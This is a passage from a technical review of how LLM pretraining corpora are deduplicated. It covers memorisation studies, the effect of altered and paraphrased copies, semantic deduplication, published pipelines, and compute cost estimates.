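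Reweighting raised the average score of 1.3-billion-parameter models on 12 tasks from 36.78 to 38.55. The models were trained on 40 billion tokens from RedPajama, a corpus whose web text still had many duplicate documents. A model trained on SlimPajama, the same corpus after MinHash deduplication, scored 37.38. The SlimPajama model did better than the reweighted one on two tasks, both tests of factual knowledge.

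Some of this gain probably has nothing to do with duplicates. Weighting by commonness also lowers the weight of uncopied pages if their phrases are ordinary enough, and reweighting improved results even on RefinedWeb, which has almost no near-duplicate documents left. Reweighting also does little to limit very frequent text, since 1,000 copies of a page at the lowest weight are drawn as often as 100 copies at the highest.

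For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues kept one document from each group of duplicates and repeated it a number of times that depended on the group's size. They chose the number for each group size based on the share of its documents that their quality filters removed. Documents from the group size with the lowest removal rate appeared ten times. Those from group sizes with a removal rate above the overall average appeared once, and the rest appeared between one and ten times.

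Penedo and colleagues' weighting replaced an earlier scheme by Tang and colleagues, which used fixed weights that rose with the number of duplicates. The earlier scheme repeated a document with 2 to 5 duplicates three times and one with more than 1,000 duplicates ten times, while Penedo and colleagues usually give the most duplicated documents a weight of 1. They found that the best group size shifts with the size of the corpus, which makes fixed weights hard to transfer from one language to another.

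Reweighting helped even in languages where deduplication alone had made little difference. The weights depend on the filters measuring quality well, but separate training runs on documents from different group sizes gave similar rankings. Repeating one document ten times differs from keeping ten near-duplicates, because the repeated copies are identical.

### Exact copies and verbatim memorisation

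A model's benchmark scores do not show how much of its training text it can reproduce. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured this in the GPT-Neo models, which have up to 6 billion parameters. They chose passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times in the training corpus, gave a model the beginning of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of passages completed rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 points. Longer prompts also raised the share, from 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450 in the largest model.

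Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generating text without a prompt produced a passage with 10 copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. They also retested two of Lee and colleagues' C4 models and confirmed that removing repeated passages reduces copying, by a factor of about 20 on their own measure. Finally, they tried three methods of telling whether a generated passage came from the training data, which did little better than guessing for passages that occurred only once.

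These studies relied on repeats already in the corpora, where frequent passages differ from rare ones in other ways. Licence notices and menus, for example, may be easier to memorise than ordinary prose. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* that models memorise simple, repetitive text after fewer copies. To isolate the effect of copying, researchers now insert passages into the training data and choose the number of copies at random. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes a design in which book excerpts appear between 1 and 128 times, with the groups balanced by how predictable the text was beforehand.

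Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained *Hubble*, the largest public set of such models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts up to 256 times each. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not reduce the models' general abilities.

Memorisation rose with the number of copies, and the 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies than the smaller one. For the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less. The number of copies needed depends on the test. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to make the passage measurably more predictable, but verbatim recall became detectable only at 16. At 16 copies, the model could also supply a missing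 detail from a biography almost every time when given the rest of the text, but it did much worse when given only the person's name.

These figures allow a rough estimate for the running example. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is one copy per 6.3 billion tokens. A thousand copies in a run the size of Olmo 3's is one per 5.9 billion, so if only this ratio mattered, an 8-billion-parameter model would be just starting to recall the passage verbatim. The 100 copies left after deduplication would be equivalent to fewer than two in the smaller Hubble corpus, where the team detected no verbatim recall of Wikipedia passages even at four copies. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a similar threshold for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, in which 94% of the memorised sequences occurred at least once per 5 million training examples, or roughly 10 billion tokens.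 But Wei and colleagues compared only two corpus sizes, too few to show that only the ratio matters, and a larger model would probably need fewer copies.

Memorisation also depends on when the model sees the copies. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not retained them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the copies throughout training. A developer who repeats the best documents near the end of training therefore increases the risk of verbatim copying.

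Developers can also reduce memorisation without removing copies. One method, goldfish loss, skips a small share of tokens when it calculates the model's errors, so the model never learns to predict them. The words just before a token determine whether it is skipped, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports a test on book excerpts, with overlap measured on a scale where identical texts score 1. After 128 copies, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most excerpts, while models trained with goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. Goldfish loss skipped only 2% of tokens, and the models trained with it did about as well as the ordinary model on benchmarks.

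*Apertus* (2025) reports that its models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained with the same method, scored about 0.18 for up to 128 copies, no higher than for unrelated books. Dilution may explain part of the result, because these models trained on far more other text than the smaller test models did.

Keeping only one copy of a passage does not always prevent memorisation. Duan and colleagues found complex passages that a model could largely reproduce even though their search had found only one occurrence in training. The model seemed to forget some of these passages and then recall them thousands of training steps later. It showed no such memory of most passages that occurred once, which may be why the Hubble models forgot early insertions on average. The two examples that Duan and colleagues print are an automated message from a chat channel about the Ubuntu operating system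 and a blog's disclaimer about product claims. Both are stock text, and the search counted a repeat only if at least 30 tokens in a row matched, so the corpus probably contained other versions of both with slightly different wording.

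## Altered and reworded copies

A matching program applies a fixed rule, such as 50 identical tokens in a row, so changing two words in a 100-token passage can be enough to prevent a match. Training has no such threshold. Passages that differ in only a few words change the model's parameters in similar ways, so an altered copy that the program misses may still help the model memorise the original.

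### Measuring what an altered copy adds

Shilov and colleagues at Imperial College London measured this effect with membership inference, which means guessing from a model's predictions whether a given text was in its training data. Models usually predict text from their training data better than comparable new text, so a low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so in their main tests the team divided the model's loss on each passage by a second model's loss on the same passage.

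They scored the guesses by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the test ranks a random passage from the training data above a random passage from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The team had a language model write 200 passages of 100 tokens each, then planted a random half of them in 100 public-domain books. Each planted passage appeared ten times in one book, once in its original form and nine times with changes. The team then further trained a finished model, usually GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, for one pass over the books, which totaled 8.8 million tokens. Finally, they tested how well the model's predictions revealed which of the 200 originals were in the books.

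For comparison, they repeated the training with one to ten exact copies of each passage. The AUC rose from 0.61 with one copy to 0.96 with ten. For any set of altered copies, this curve gives the number of exact copies, ν, that would have produced the same AUC. The team calls the value of a single altered copy its exact duplicate equivalent:

ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1)

Subtracting 1 from both numbers leaves out the original, so ρ covers only the nine altered copies. In one run, the team replaced ten tokens in each altered copy, and the AUC matched that of 6.36 exact copies. The nine altered copies therefore had the same effect as 5.36 exact ones, which gives a ρ of about 0.60. The average over five runs was 0.65.

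### Shared wording counts for more than shared meaning

The values below are for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. A "plausible" replacement is one of the ten tokens to which another language model assigned the highest probability in that position.

| Change to each altered copy | ρ |
|---|---|
| 5 of 100 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.78 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
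| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 20 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.45 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| Ten-token pieces shuffled until half of all token pairs are in reverse order | 0.44 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral-7B | 0.21 |
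| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |

Three other models, from Google, Microsoft and Meta, gave similar results. Across all four, ρ was 0.60 to 0.65 with 10% of the tokens replaced and 0.13 to 0.19 with half replaced.

The models evidently learned to connect pieces of a passage across inserted tokens. When the team scattered a passage's 20-token pieces throughout the training data, ρ was 0.48. When the pieces stayed together with a random token between them, ρ was 0.83. The team suspects, but did not test, that the model's attention mechanism, which weighs how much each earlier token matters for predicting the next one, learns to ignore the inserted tokens.

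Preserving the meaning raised ρ only a little. With ten tokens replaced, ρ was 0.65 when the replacements were plausible and 0.54 when they were random. Replacing 15 tokens with plausible ones lowered it to 0.52, so five more replacements reduced ρ slightly more than using random tokens did. The results also barely changed when the original passages were close to gibberish.

The differences between the paraphrases also suggest that ρ depends on overlap with the original text. A 100-token passage has 97 4-grams. On average, GPT-4o's paraphrases kept 29 of them, Mistral's kept 16 and Llama's kept 8, and ρ fell in the same order. It is less clear whether the shared meaning added to the effect of this overlap. Replacing 25 tokens at random left 33 4-grams, more than GPT-4o's paraphrases kept, but gave a slightly lower ρ of 0.29. But replacing half the tokens with plausible ones leaves only about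 six 4-grams, fewer than Llama's paraphrases kept, and its ρ of 0.19 is higher than theirs. The overlap also varied widely between paraphrases, so a few near-copies may account for much of the effect.

Ntumba (2026) reported in the university's press release, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, that modified or reworded text can contribute nearly as much to memorisation as exact copies. This is fair for light edits, but the paraphrases contributed only an eighth to a third as much as exact copies.

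Membership inference can detect a passage that the model could never recite, so the team also gave the models the first 50 tokens of each passage and compared the continuation with the original using BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo scored 0.06 after training on one copy and 0.31 after ten exact copies. When nine of the ten copies had ten tokens altered in each, it scored 0.17, so it kept a little under half of the increase that exact copies produced. Even after ten exact copies, the model recited only five of 100 passages exactly.

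The largest models in the study had about 3 billion parameters, and all of them had finished their main training before the team added the books. Ten copies in 8.8 million tokens is about 6,700 times as dense as 1,000 copies in a run the size of Olmo 3's. The values of ρ hardly changed with the learning rate or between the 1.3- and 2.7-billion-parameter models, which makes it more likely that they hold in other conditions, but the team did not test them in a large model trained from scratch. Every test included one exact copy, so the team did not measure the effect of altered copies on their own.

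### Deleting the exact copies

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. The team then deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token passages and trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text.

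The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. The team picked a few of these at random and searched the training data for similar text. For each one, they found near-copies within 20 edits that the exact-match deletion had missed.

They then used a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared even one 5-gram with one of the passages. The retrained model could complete only about 1% of the passages, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Altered copies can therefore be enough for verbatim recall, at least of short passages. The experiment does not show how many copies it takes, and passages that a model can complete probably have more copies than most.

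Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts, gives similar evidence. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that the sequences Pythia-1.4B memorised shared many more 8-grams with the rest of the fine-tuning data than did other sequences the model had learned in a similar way. This is only a correlation, but it fits the effect of overlap in the Imperial experiments.

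Models can also retain a particular wording separately from its meaning. For the Hubble models, Wei and colleagues inserted only one sentence from each pair of paraphrases into the training data. After as few as four copies, the models began to assign a higher probability to the inserted sentence than to its paraphrase.

### Altered copies in a deduplicated corpus

Shilov and colleagues also looked for altered copies in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose developers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They searched for copies of a small sample of passages instead of comparing every pair.

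The team first built a suffix array to find repeated sequences of exactly 100 tokens, and found more than 700,000 that occurred at least 1,000 times. If this count includes overlapping sequences, as such counts normally do, the number of separate texts is much smaller, since a repeated licence of 1,000 tokens contains 901 such sequences. The team then chose 100 at random from the sequences with about 1,000 copies, leaving out those that mostly repeated the same few tokens.

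They then moved a 100-token window through the corpus one token at a time. Whenever the window shared at least 50 tokens with a chosen sequence, they calculated the edit distance between the two in tokens. Scanning 5% of the corpus took 96 hours on 80 processors, and they multiplied the counts by 20 to estimate the total. The estimate is reasonable because the corpus was in random order, although the count for any one sequence is imprecise.

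On average, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had about 3,000 more within ten edits, 4,000 within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50 edits. These altered copies included software licences with different formatting, slightly different excerpts from books, and the template for articles on French communes.

To check whether real alterations behave like artificial ones, the team repeated the membership test with copies from the corpus. ρ was 0.71 for copies within ten edits, 0.67 for 21 to 30 edits, and 0.32 for 41 to 50. If these values hold in ordinary training, the 3,000 copies within ten edits add as much to memorisation as about 2,100 exact copies, roughly twice as much as the 1,000 exact copies do.

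These numbers are for passages the team chose because they were common. Most text has far fewer copies of any kind. The team did not try to estimate the total number of altered copies in the corpus.

Searching for repeated strings removes only some of these copies. With the usual minimum match length of 50 tokens, about 2,500 altered copies per sequence remained within 20 edits, and 6,000 within 30 edits. Lowering the minimum to 20 tokens still left thousands at distances of 20 to 50 edits, where ρ was at least 0.2. These estimates are probably too high, because the team counted a copy as removed only if it shared a long enough run of tokens with the chosen sequence, and many altered copies are exact copies of one another. If 500 websites use the same modified licence, for example, a real deduplication run would find those copies even if they no longer matched the original.

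A short calculation shows why small changes have such a large effect on matching. If some tokens in a 100-token passage change at random positions, the chance that an unbroken run remains is:

| Tokens changed | A run of 50 remains | A run of 20 remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 74% | 100% |
| 5 | 17% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 81% |
| 20 | Practically 0% | 14% |

A 50-token search almost always misses a copy with ten changes, yet each such copy has about two-thirds of the effect of an exact one. A Bloom filter over 5-grams would also miss most of these copies, because only about 58% of their 5-grams are unchanged and Gowtham and colleagues' program needs 80% to delete a paragraph.

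In version (c) of the running example, 1,000 different pages contain the same 100-token passage with a few words changed. Suppose one copy is the original and each of the other 999 differs from it in ten random places. A 50-token search would leave about 992 of the altered copies. At a ρ of 0.65, these and the original would contribute as much to memorisation as about 650 exact copies. In version (b), where all 1,000 copies are identical, a Bloom filter run separately on 100 random shards leaves about 100, so the copies remaining in version (c) would contribute more than six times as much. In version (d), where every page paraphrases the passage, the 1,000 copies contribute as much as 130 to 340 exact ones. These figures are rough because the values of ρ come from small models and much denser repetition.

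### Removing text with the same meaning

Translations and thorough paraphrases share too few n-grams with the original for any of these searches to find them. Developers can look for them with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Developers can measure this similarity with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

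SemDeDup, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2023, groups the embeddings into clusters. Within each cluster, it compares every pair of documents and keeps only one from any set whose similarity is above a threshold. A successor, D4, then clusters the remaining documents again and discards the most typical ones, those nearest the centre of their cluster. Shilov and colleagues cite training efficiency gains of up to 15% for smaller language models trained on semantically deduplicated data.

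Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, the slides for a talk on the deletion experiment, dismisses embedding similarity as too expensive for trillions of tokens. For whole documents, the arithmetic suggests otherwise. An embedding model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads. With 300 million parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this comes to:

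2 × (3 × 10⁸) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²¹ operations

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same text takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, 80 times as many as creating the embeddings. An NVIDIA H100 GPU can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the embeddings would take roughly 6,000 GPU-hours.

Scaling up from a real run gives a similar figure. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) embedded 260 GB of text in about two days on eight H100s. At that speed, 60 TB would take about 89,000 GPU-hours. Their embedding model had 8 billion parameters, so a model with 300 million should need about 3,300 GPU-hours at the same efficiency.

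The developer must then find the similar pairs. The embeddings of ten billion documents, with 768 numbers each, take up about 15 TB at two bytes per number. Comparing all 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs would take about 8 × 10²² operations, nearly nine times as many as creating the embeddings. Dividing the documents into 100,000 equal clusters and comparing only within each cluster cuts the comparisons by a factor of 100,000, so this step takes little compute. As with splitting a corpus into shards, the program never compares duplicates that end up in different clusters.

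Embedding whole documents can miss repeated passages. If two long pages paraphrase the same paragraph but otherwise discuss different subjects, their embeddings will be far apart. To detect the paraphrase, the developer would have to embed each passage separately. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains 150 billion passages of 100 tokens, and their embeddings take up 230 TB. Even then, the paraphrased text might begin in the middle of one passage and end in the next. Overlapping passages would reduce this problem but increase computation and storage.

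Choosing a threshold is also difficult. Spiesberger and colleagues searched part of the training data for Olmo 3 for tasks equivalent to those in two programming benchmarks, and used a language model to judge the closest matches. Among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8, between 60% and 85% were real duplicates. A filter with that threshold would therefore be wrong about 15% to 40% of its matches, and would miss duplicates with lower scores.

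N-gram methods did far worse at finding these duplicates. MinHash combined with a check for shared 13-grams caught less than 0.1% of the confirmed pairs, and the best single method caught 6.5%. However, the team defined semantic duplicates broadly, counting two texts as duplicates if solving the task in one is enough to solve the task in the other. A developer might want to keep two different solutions to the same exercise. Some developers add rewordings on purpose, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-CC.

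### Whether meaning matters more to larger models

*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that semantic duplicates become more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. The argument is based on a document's gradient, the direction in which training on that document would change the model's parameters. If two documents have nearly the same gradient, training on the second largely repeats the effect of training on the first.

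The team made altered versions of 1,000 educational web pages. They translated the pages into Chinese, French and German, and made surface changes, such as dropping 5% of the words or capitalising every other letter. They then compared the cosine similarity between the gradients of each page and its altered versions with the similarity between the gradients of unrelated English pages.

In the smaller models, a translation was often no closer to the original than an unrelated English page was, and sometimes further away. The gradient depended mainly on surface features such as language and capital letters. In larger and more capable models, translations were consistently closer than unrelated pages. The similarity also increased during training, and larger models reached a given level of similarity in fewer steps.

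This is good evidence that larger models respond more to content, but weaker evidence that they treat a translation as a duplicate, because the comparison pages were on unrelated subjects. A translation shares its topic with the original, and often names and numbers too. Using comparison pages on the same topic would show how much of the similarity comes from the topic alone.

The team also studied how often similar documents occur. They embedded about 190 million educational web pages, drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million, and measured how close each page was to its nearest neighbour in the sample. The average similarity rose slowly and predictably as samples grew to about a million pages, but much faster beyond ten million. In a corpus of 44 million pages of synthetic text, the faster rise began at a sample size about a tenth as large as for the web pages.

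Sample size may explain part of this pattern. If a page has one close relative among the 190 million, a sample of one million that contains the page has a 0.5% chance of also containing the relative. With a sample of 100 million, the chance is 53%. Related pages therefore turn up together more often as the sample approaches the size of the whole corpus. The synthetic corpus is less than a quarter as large, so this would happen at smaller sample sizes there even if its text were equally varied. Larger corpora probably do contain more semantic duplicates per page, but the experiment does not show how quickly the number grows.

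Kazdan and colleagues trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on pages drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. The smaller models did almost as well with a small pool as with practically unlimited text, but the gap widened as models got larger. However, the larger models trained on more tokens, so their training repeated each page more often. If a page has 1,000 tokens and a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model goes through a pool of 100,000 pages about seven times and the largest about 69 times.

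These repeats were exact copies, which the team used as a worst case because it could not afford to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates. Chudnovsky and colleagues also note that deduplicated corpora still contain paraphrased templates and pages with the same content, but they repeated only exact copies. Neither team measured how much semantic duplicates harm a model's general ability.

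Kazdan and colleagues connect their measurements in a formula. Suppose that a model trains on n documents, which express K different meanings equally often, and that s is the gradient similarity of two documents with the same meaning. The documents are then worth this many independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + s(n − 1)/K)

With 10 million documents and 1 million meanings, each meaning appears about ten times. If s is 0.1, as it might be in a weak model, the corpus is worth about 5 million independent documents. If s is 0.5, it is worth about 1.7 million, and if s is 1, about 0.9 million. The same corpus would therefore be worth less to a more capable model. However, the formula treats gradients as fixed, while a model that has learned from one version may learn something different from the next.

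### Whether the findings conflict

The Imperial study found that memorisation depends mostly on shared tokens, while Kazdan and colleagues found that gradients reflect meaning more as models get larger. These results are compatible because they concern different effects of training. For example, a model may learn the same facts from a French translation of a news story as from the English original, making the original less useful for training, without becoming better able to reproduce the English text.

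Spiesberger and colleagues provide some evidence for this distinction. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on half of a benchmark's questions, using either exact copies or semantic duplicates, and tested it on both halves. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MuSR (reasoning about stories), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), and MBPP (short programming tasks).

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Exact copies: same half | Exact copies: other half | Semantic duplicates: same half | Semantic duplicates: other half |
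|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MBPP, exact copies of half the questions helped mainly with that half, while semantic duplicates helped about equally with both halves. This would be expected if shared wording produces recall and shared meaning produces a more general skill. On MuSR, the two kinds of duplicate had the same effect, and the model improved just as much on questions it had not trained on, so it must have learned how to handle that type of question. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases hardly helped. The ZebraLogic and MBPP results are harder to interpret because the original training data already contained many duplicates of those questions.

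The two studies could still disagree about large models. Shilov and colleagues tested paraphrases in only one model, with 1.3 billion parameters. If the gradients of a much larger model mostly reflect meaning, paraphrases might also contribute more to its memory of the exact wording. ρ for paraphrases would then rise with model size, and matching tokens would predict memorisation less accurately.

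An experiment to settle this could follow the design of the Hubble models. Researchers would train models from scratch at several sizes, from about 1 billion to at least 70 billion parameters, and insert randomly chosen passages into the training data. Some passages would appear only as exact copies, and others as one original with altered copies, paraphrases or translations. Passages in a control group would appear as one original with unrelated texts on the same topic. Translations into a language with a different script would be especially informative, because they share almost no tokens with the original.

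The researchers would then measure recall of the original wording separately from knowledge of its content. If ρ for translations stayed near zero at every model size while knowledge of the content improved, both studies would be right about the effects they measured. If ρ rose steadily with model size, the Imperial result would apply only to small models. To test whether semantic duplicates also harm general ability, the researchers would need a second set of models, trained on equal amounts of text in which exact copies, rewordings or new documents make up the same share.

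## What published pipelines do, and whether cost explains it

Most documented pipelines remove duplicate documents across a large part of the corpus. Those that also look for repeated passages usually search for exact matches, and within smaller parts of the corpus. Cost is the usual explanation, and it can be checked against published timings.

### What developers report

*GneissWeb* (2025) describes a typical combination of removing near-duplicate documents and then removing repeated strings. Its developers, at IBM, started from FineWeb, which already had most near-duplicate documents removed within each snapshot. They split each snapshot into shards and removed strings of 50 or more tokens that repeated within a shard, keeping the first occurrence. *CCI4.0* (2025) describes the same two steps for a Chinese and English corpus, but with a minimum string length several times the usual 50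 tokens. *CORTEX* (2026) describes a search for identical documents only. The program normalises each text and sorts the texts into buckets by a 128-bit fingerprint, so it can search the whole corpus one bucket at a time.

Older pipelines already covered most of these options. *CCNet* removed repeated paragraphs, which made up 70% of the text in a snapshot. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes MinHash followed by a search for repeated strings of 50 tokens, and compares three ways of treating those strings: cutting them out, dropping any document that consisted largely of them, and leaving the text intact but not training the model to predict the repeated part.

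According to Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, the developers removed near-duplicate documents across the whole corpus, then deleted lines that appeared more than six times in a group of 30 million documents. They noticed that the line deletion also removed some good text, but reported strong improvements in their tests. Because the rule counts copies within each group, a line can be repeated many times across the corpus and mostly survive. If ten billion pages were split at random into 333 such groups, a line with 1,000 copies would appear about three times in each, and roughly 92% of its copies would remain.

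The table lists the newest pipelines first.

| Pipeline | Unit | What counts as a duplicate | Text searched together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CORTEX*, 2026 | Documents | Identical normalised text | Whole corpus |
| Gowtham and colleagues, 2026 | Paragraphs | Over 80% of n-grams already in the filter | Two snapshots |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Documents | Similarity of 0.7 | Whole corpus |
| | Lines and sentences | Identical normalised text | Whole corpus |
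| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Documents | Near copies | All releases so far |
| *Olmo 3*, web text, 2025 | Documents | Identical text | Whole corpus |
| | Documents | Similarity of 0.8 | One of 32 shards |
| | Strings | 500 identical bytes | One of 56 or 57 shards |
| *GneissWeb*, 2025 | Documents | Similarity of about 0.75 | One snapshot |
| | Strings | 50 identical tokens | Part of one snapshot |
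| FineWeb2, 2025 | Documents | Near copies | All snapshots, one language at a time |
| Nemotron-CC, 2024 | Documents | Near copies | 99 snapshots |
| | Strings | Identical text | An eighth of a snapshot |
| *DataComp-LM*, 2024 | Paragraphs and documents | N-grams already in the filter | One of 100 shards |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Documents | Near copies | Whole corpus |
| | Lines | More than six occurrences | 30 million documents |
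| *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, 2023 | Strings | 50 identical tokens | One shard |
| *CCNet*, 2019 | Paragraphs | Identical normalised text | Between one and all of a snapshot's 1,600 shards |

Even detailed reports can leave important points unclear. According to the main text of *Olmo 3*, the program used in the last stage keeps at least one occurrence of each repeated string, but according to the appendix it removes them all. For a passage with many copies, this determines whether about one copy per shard remains or practically none. The number of shards also differs, from 57 in the main text to 56 in the appendix, though this hardly matters.

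The leading closed laboratories disclose much less. In 2020, OpenAI described how it searched for near-duplicate documents for GPT-3, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of how it built the dataset. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 and Google's model card for Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, list deduplication among the cleaning steps but give no method, scope or threshold.

### The argument from cost

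Wang and colleagues say that developers build suffix arrays shard by shard because of cost. The general argument is that passage-level deduplication is expensive, so developers skip it or run it in shards, and repeated passages reach the model as a result.

"Expensive" could refer to processor time, memory or the work of writing and maintaining the software. Processor time is the easiest to compare with the cost of training.

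For comparison, *Olmo 3* reports that the main pretraining of its 32-billion-parameter model, on 5.5 trillion tokens, took 9.5 days on 512 H100 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024. That is about 977,000 GPU-hours, or $1.95 million at the $2 per hour that the developers use. The paper doesn't give the cost of deduplication, but the filtering that came before it cost about $11,300, for 1,030 hours on large cloud machines at $11 per hour.

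Son and colleagues used 93 GPU-hours to check 1.2 trillion tokens for near-duplicate documents. If the time grows in proportion to the text, 15 trillion tokens would take about 1,160 GPU-hours. Their timings roughly support this, since a corpus with 7.7 times as many tokens as C4 took 6.8 times as long. However, in their formula, the number of comparisons within buckets grows with the number of documents to the power of 1.5. Applying that to the comparison stage raises the estimate to 3,700 GPU-hours. These were V100s, which are much slower than H100s, so counting the hours as equal exaggerates deduplication's share of the compute. Even counted that way, the two estimates are between 0.1% and 0.4% of the training run's GPU-hours.

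The best public timing for removing repeated passages still comes from Lee and colleagues, who built a suffix array for C4 and removed the repeats in at most 13 hours on one machine. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens has about 86 times as much text, so it would take about 1,100 machine-hours if the developer split it into shards of manageable size. The Olmo developers sorted raw text byte by byte, which could take twice the time because raw text is about twice the length of the token codes that Lee and colleagues sorted.

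The next table applies the same method to other searches. All figures except the upper one in the first row are based on time growing in proportion to the amount of text. The prices used are $2 per GPU-hour and $11 per machine-hour, or $20 per machine-hour for the larger machines that Yang and colleagues used. The figures exclude storage and salaries.

| Search of 15 trillion tokens | Timing from | Estimated time | Estimated cost | Share of the Olmo pretraining cost |
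|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate documents, on GPUs | Son and colleagues | 1,160–3,700 GPU-hours | $2,300–7,400 | 0.1–0.4% |
| Near-duplicate documents, on ordinary processors | Yang and colleagues | 60 machine-hours | $1,200 | 0.06% |
| Repeated paragraphs, with a Bloom filter | Gowtham and colleagues | 40 machine-hours | $400 | 0.02% |
| Repeated strings, with suffix arrays in shards | Lee and colleagues | 1,100–2,200 machine-hours | $12,000–25,000 | 0.6–1.3% |
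| Altered copies of 100 known passages | Shilov and colleagues | 29,000 machine-hours | $315,000 | 16% |

These estimates could be several times too high or too low, but the conclusion would still hold for exact matches. Searching for repeated strings costs about as much as the filtering that the Olmo developers had already paid for. The share is even smaller for larger models. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly 25 million H100-hours, or $50 million, so $25,000 would be 0.05% of the training cost.

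Removing repeated passages may also save more than it costs. The last stage of the *Olmo 3* pipeline removed 14% of the web text, and web text made up about 76% of the training mix. If these passages had stayed in and made up the same share of the web text used in training, the 32-billion-parameter model would have trained on about 0.6 trillion tokens of them. At its measured speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, that would have taken 83,000 GPU-hours, or $166,000. Finding the passages probably cost about a tenth as much. The saving is smaller if the later quality filter would have discarded many of the pages containing them anyway, or if the model would have learned something from the repeats.

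Searching for altered passages probably does take too much processor time. The timing in the last row of the table comes from a research program, and a purpose-built index would be faster, but a developer would have to look for copies of every passage in the corpus, not just 100.

### Memory and networks

Exact searches take little processor time but can need a lot of memory. The estimate for suffix arrays assumes that each shard fits on one machine, and memory appears to limit shard size. The Olmo shards held roughly 740 GB each and those in *DataComp-LM* about 700 GB, just under the 768 GB of memory in Lee and colleagues' machine.

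A developer could rent more memory. The 78 machines needed for 60 TB of text would cost $144,000 a week at $11 per hour each. That is 7% of the cost of the Olmo run and 0.3% of that of the 400-billion-parameter run. The harder problem is that the usual software runs on one machine, so someone would have to design a different program.

Even the simpler search for near-duplicate documents creates heavy network traffic. At the rate Son and colleagues measured for NVIDIA's toolkit, 60 TB of text would require transferring about 2,000 TB of data. Their own system would transfer about 240 TB.

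Memory used to be a serious limit on finding near-duplicate documents too. Yang and colleagues found that a conventional MinHash index takes about 6.5 kilobytes of memory per document. The index exceeded their limit of 900 gibibytes after 174 million documents, and ten billion would need about 65 TB. PUFFER instead stores 128 bytes per document on disk, or 1.3 TB for ten billion. Zyphra, which built PUFFER, has used it on more than 30 billion documents. Developers who split their corpora before such tools existed may have had little choice, but memory is now a much weaker reason to do so.

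Memory also doesn't explain why developers don't count repeated lines across the whole corpus. Wang and colleagues describe this as a standard operation in common data-processing software. Khan and colleagues found that paragraph-level methods ran relatively fast on 39 million academic papers, while the standard MinHash index was the slowest method they tested at that scale. They excluded the n-gram methods from this test because those methods were too slow. The running time of passage-level deduplication therefore depends heavily on the method.

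### Repeating the search for each release

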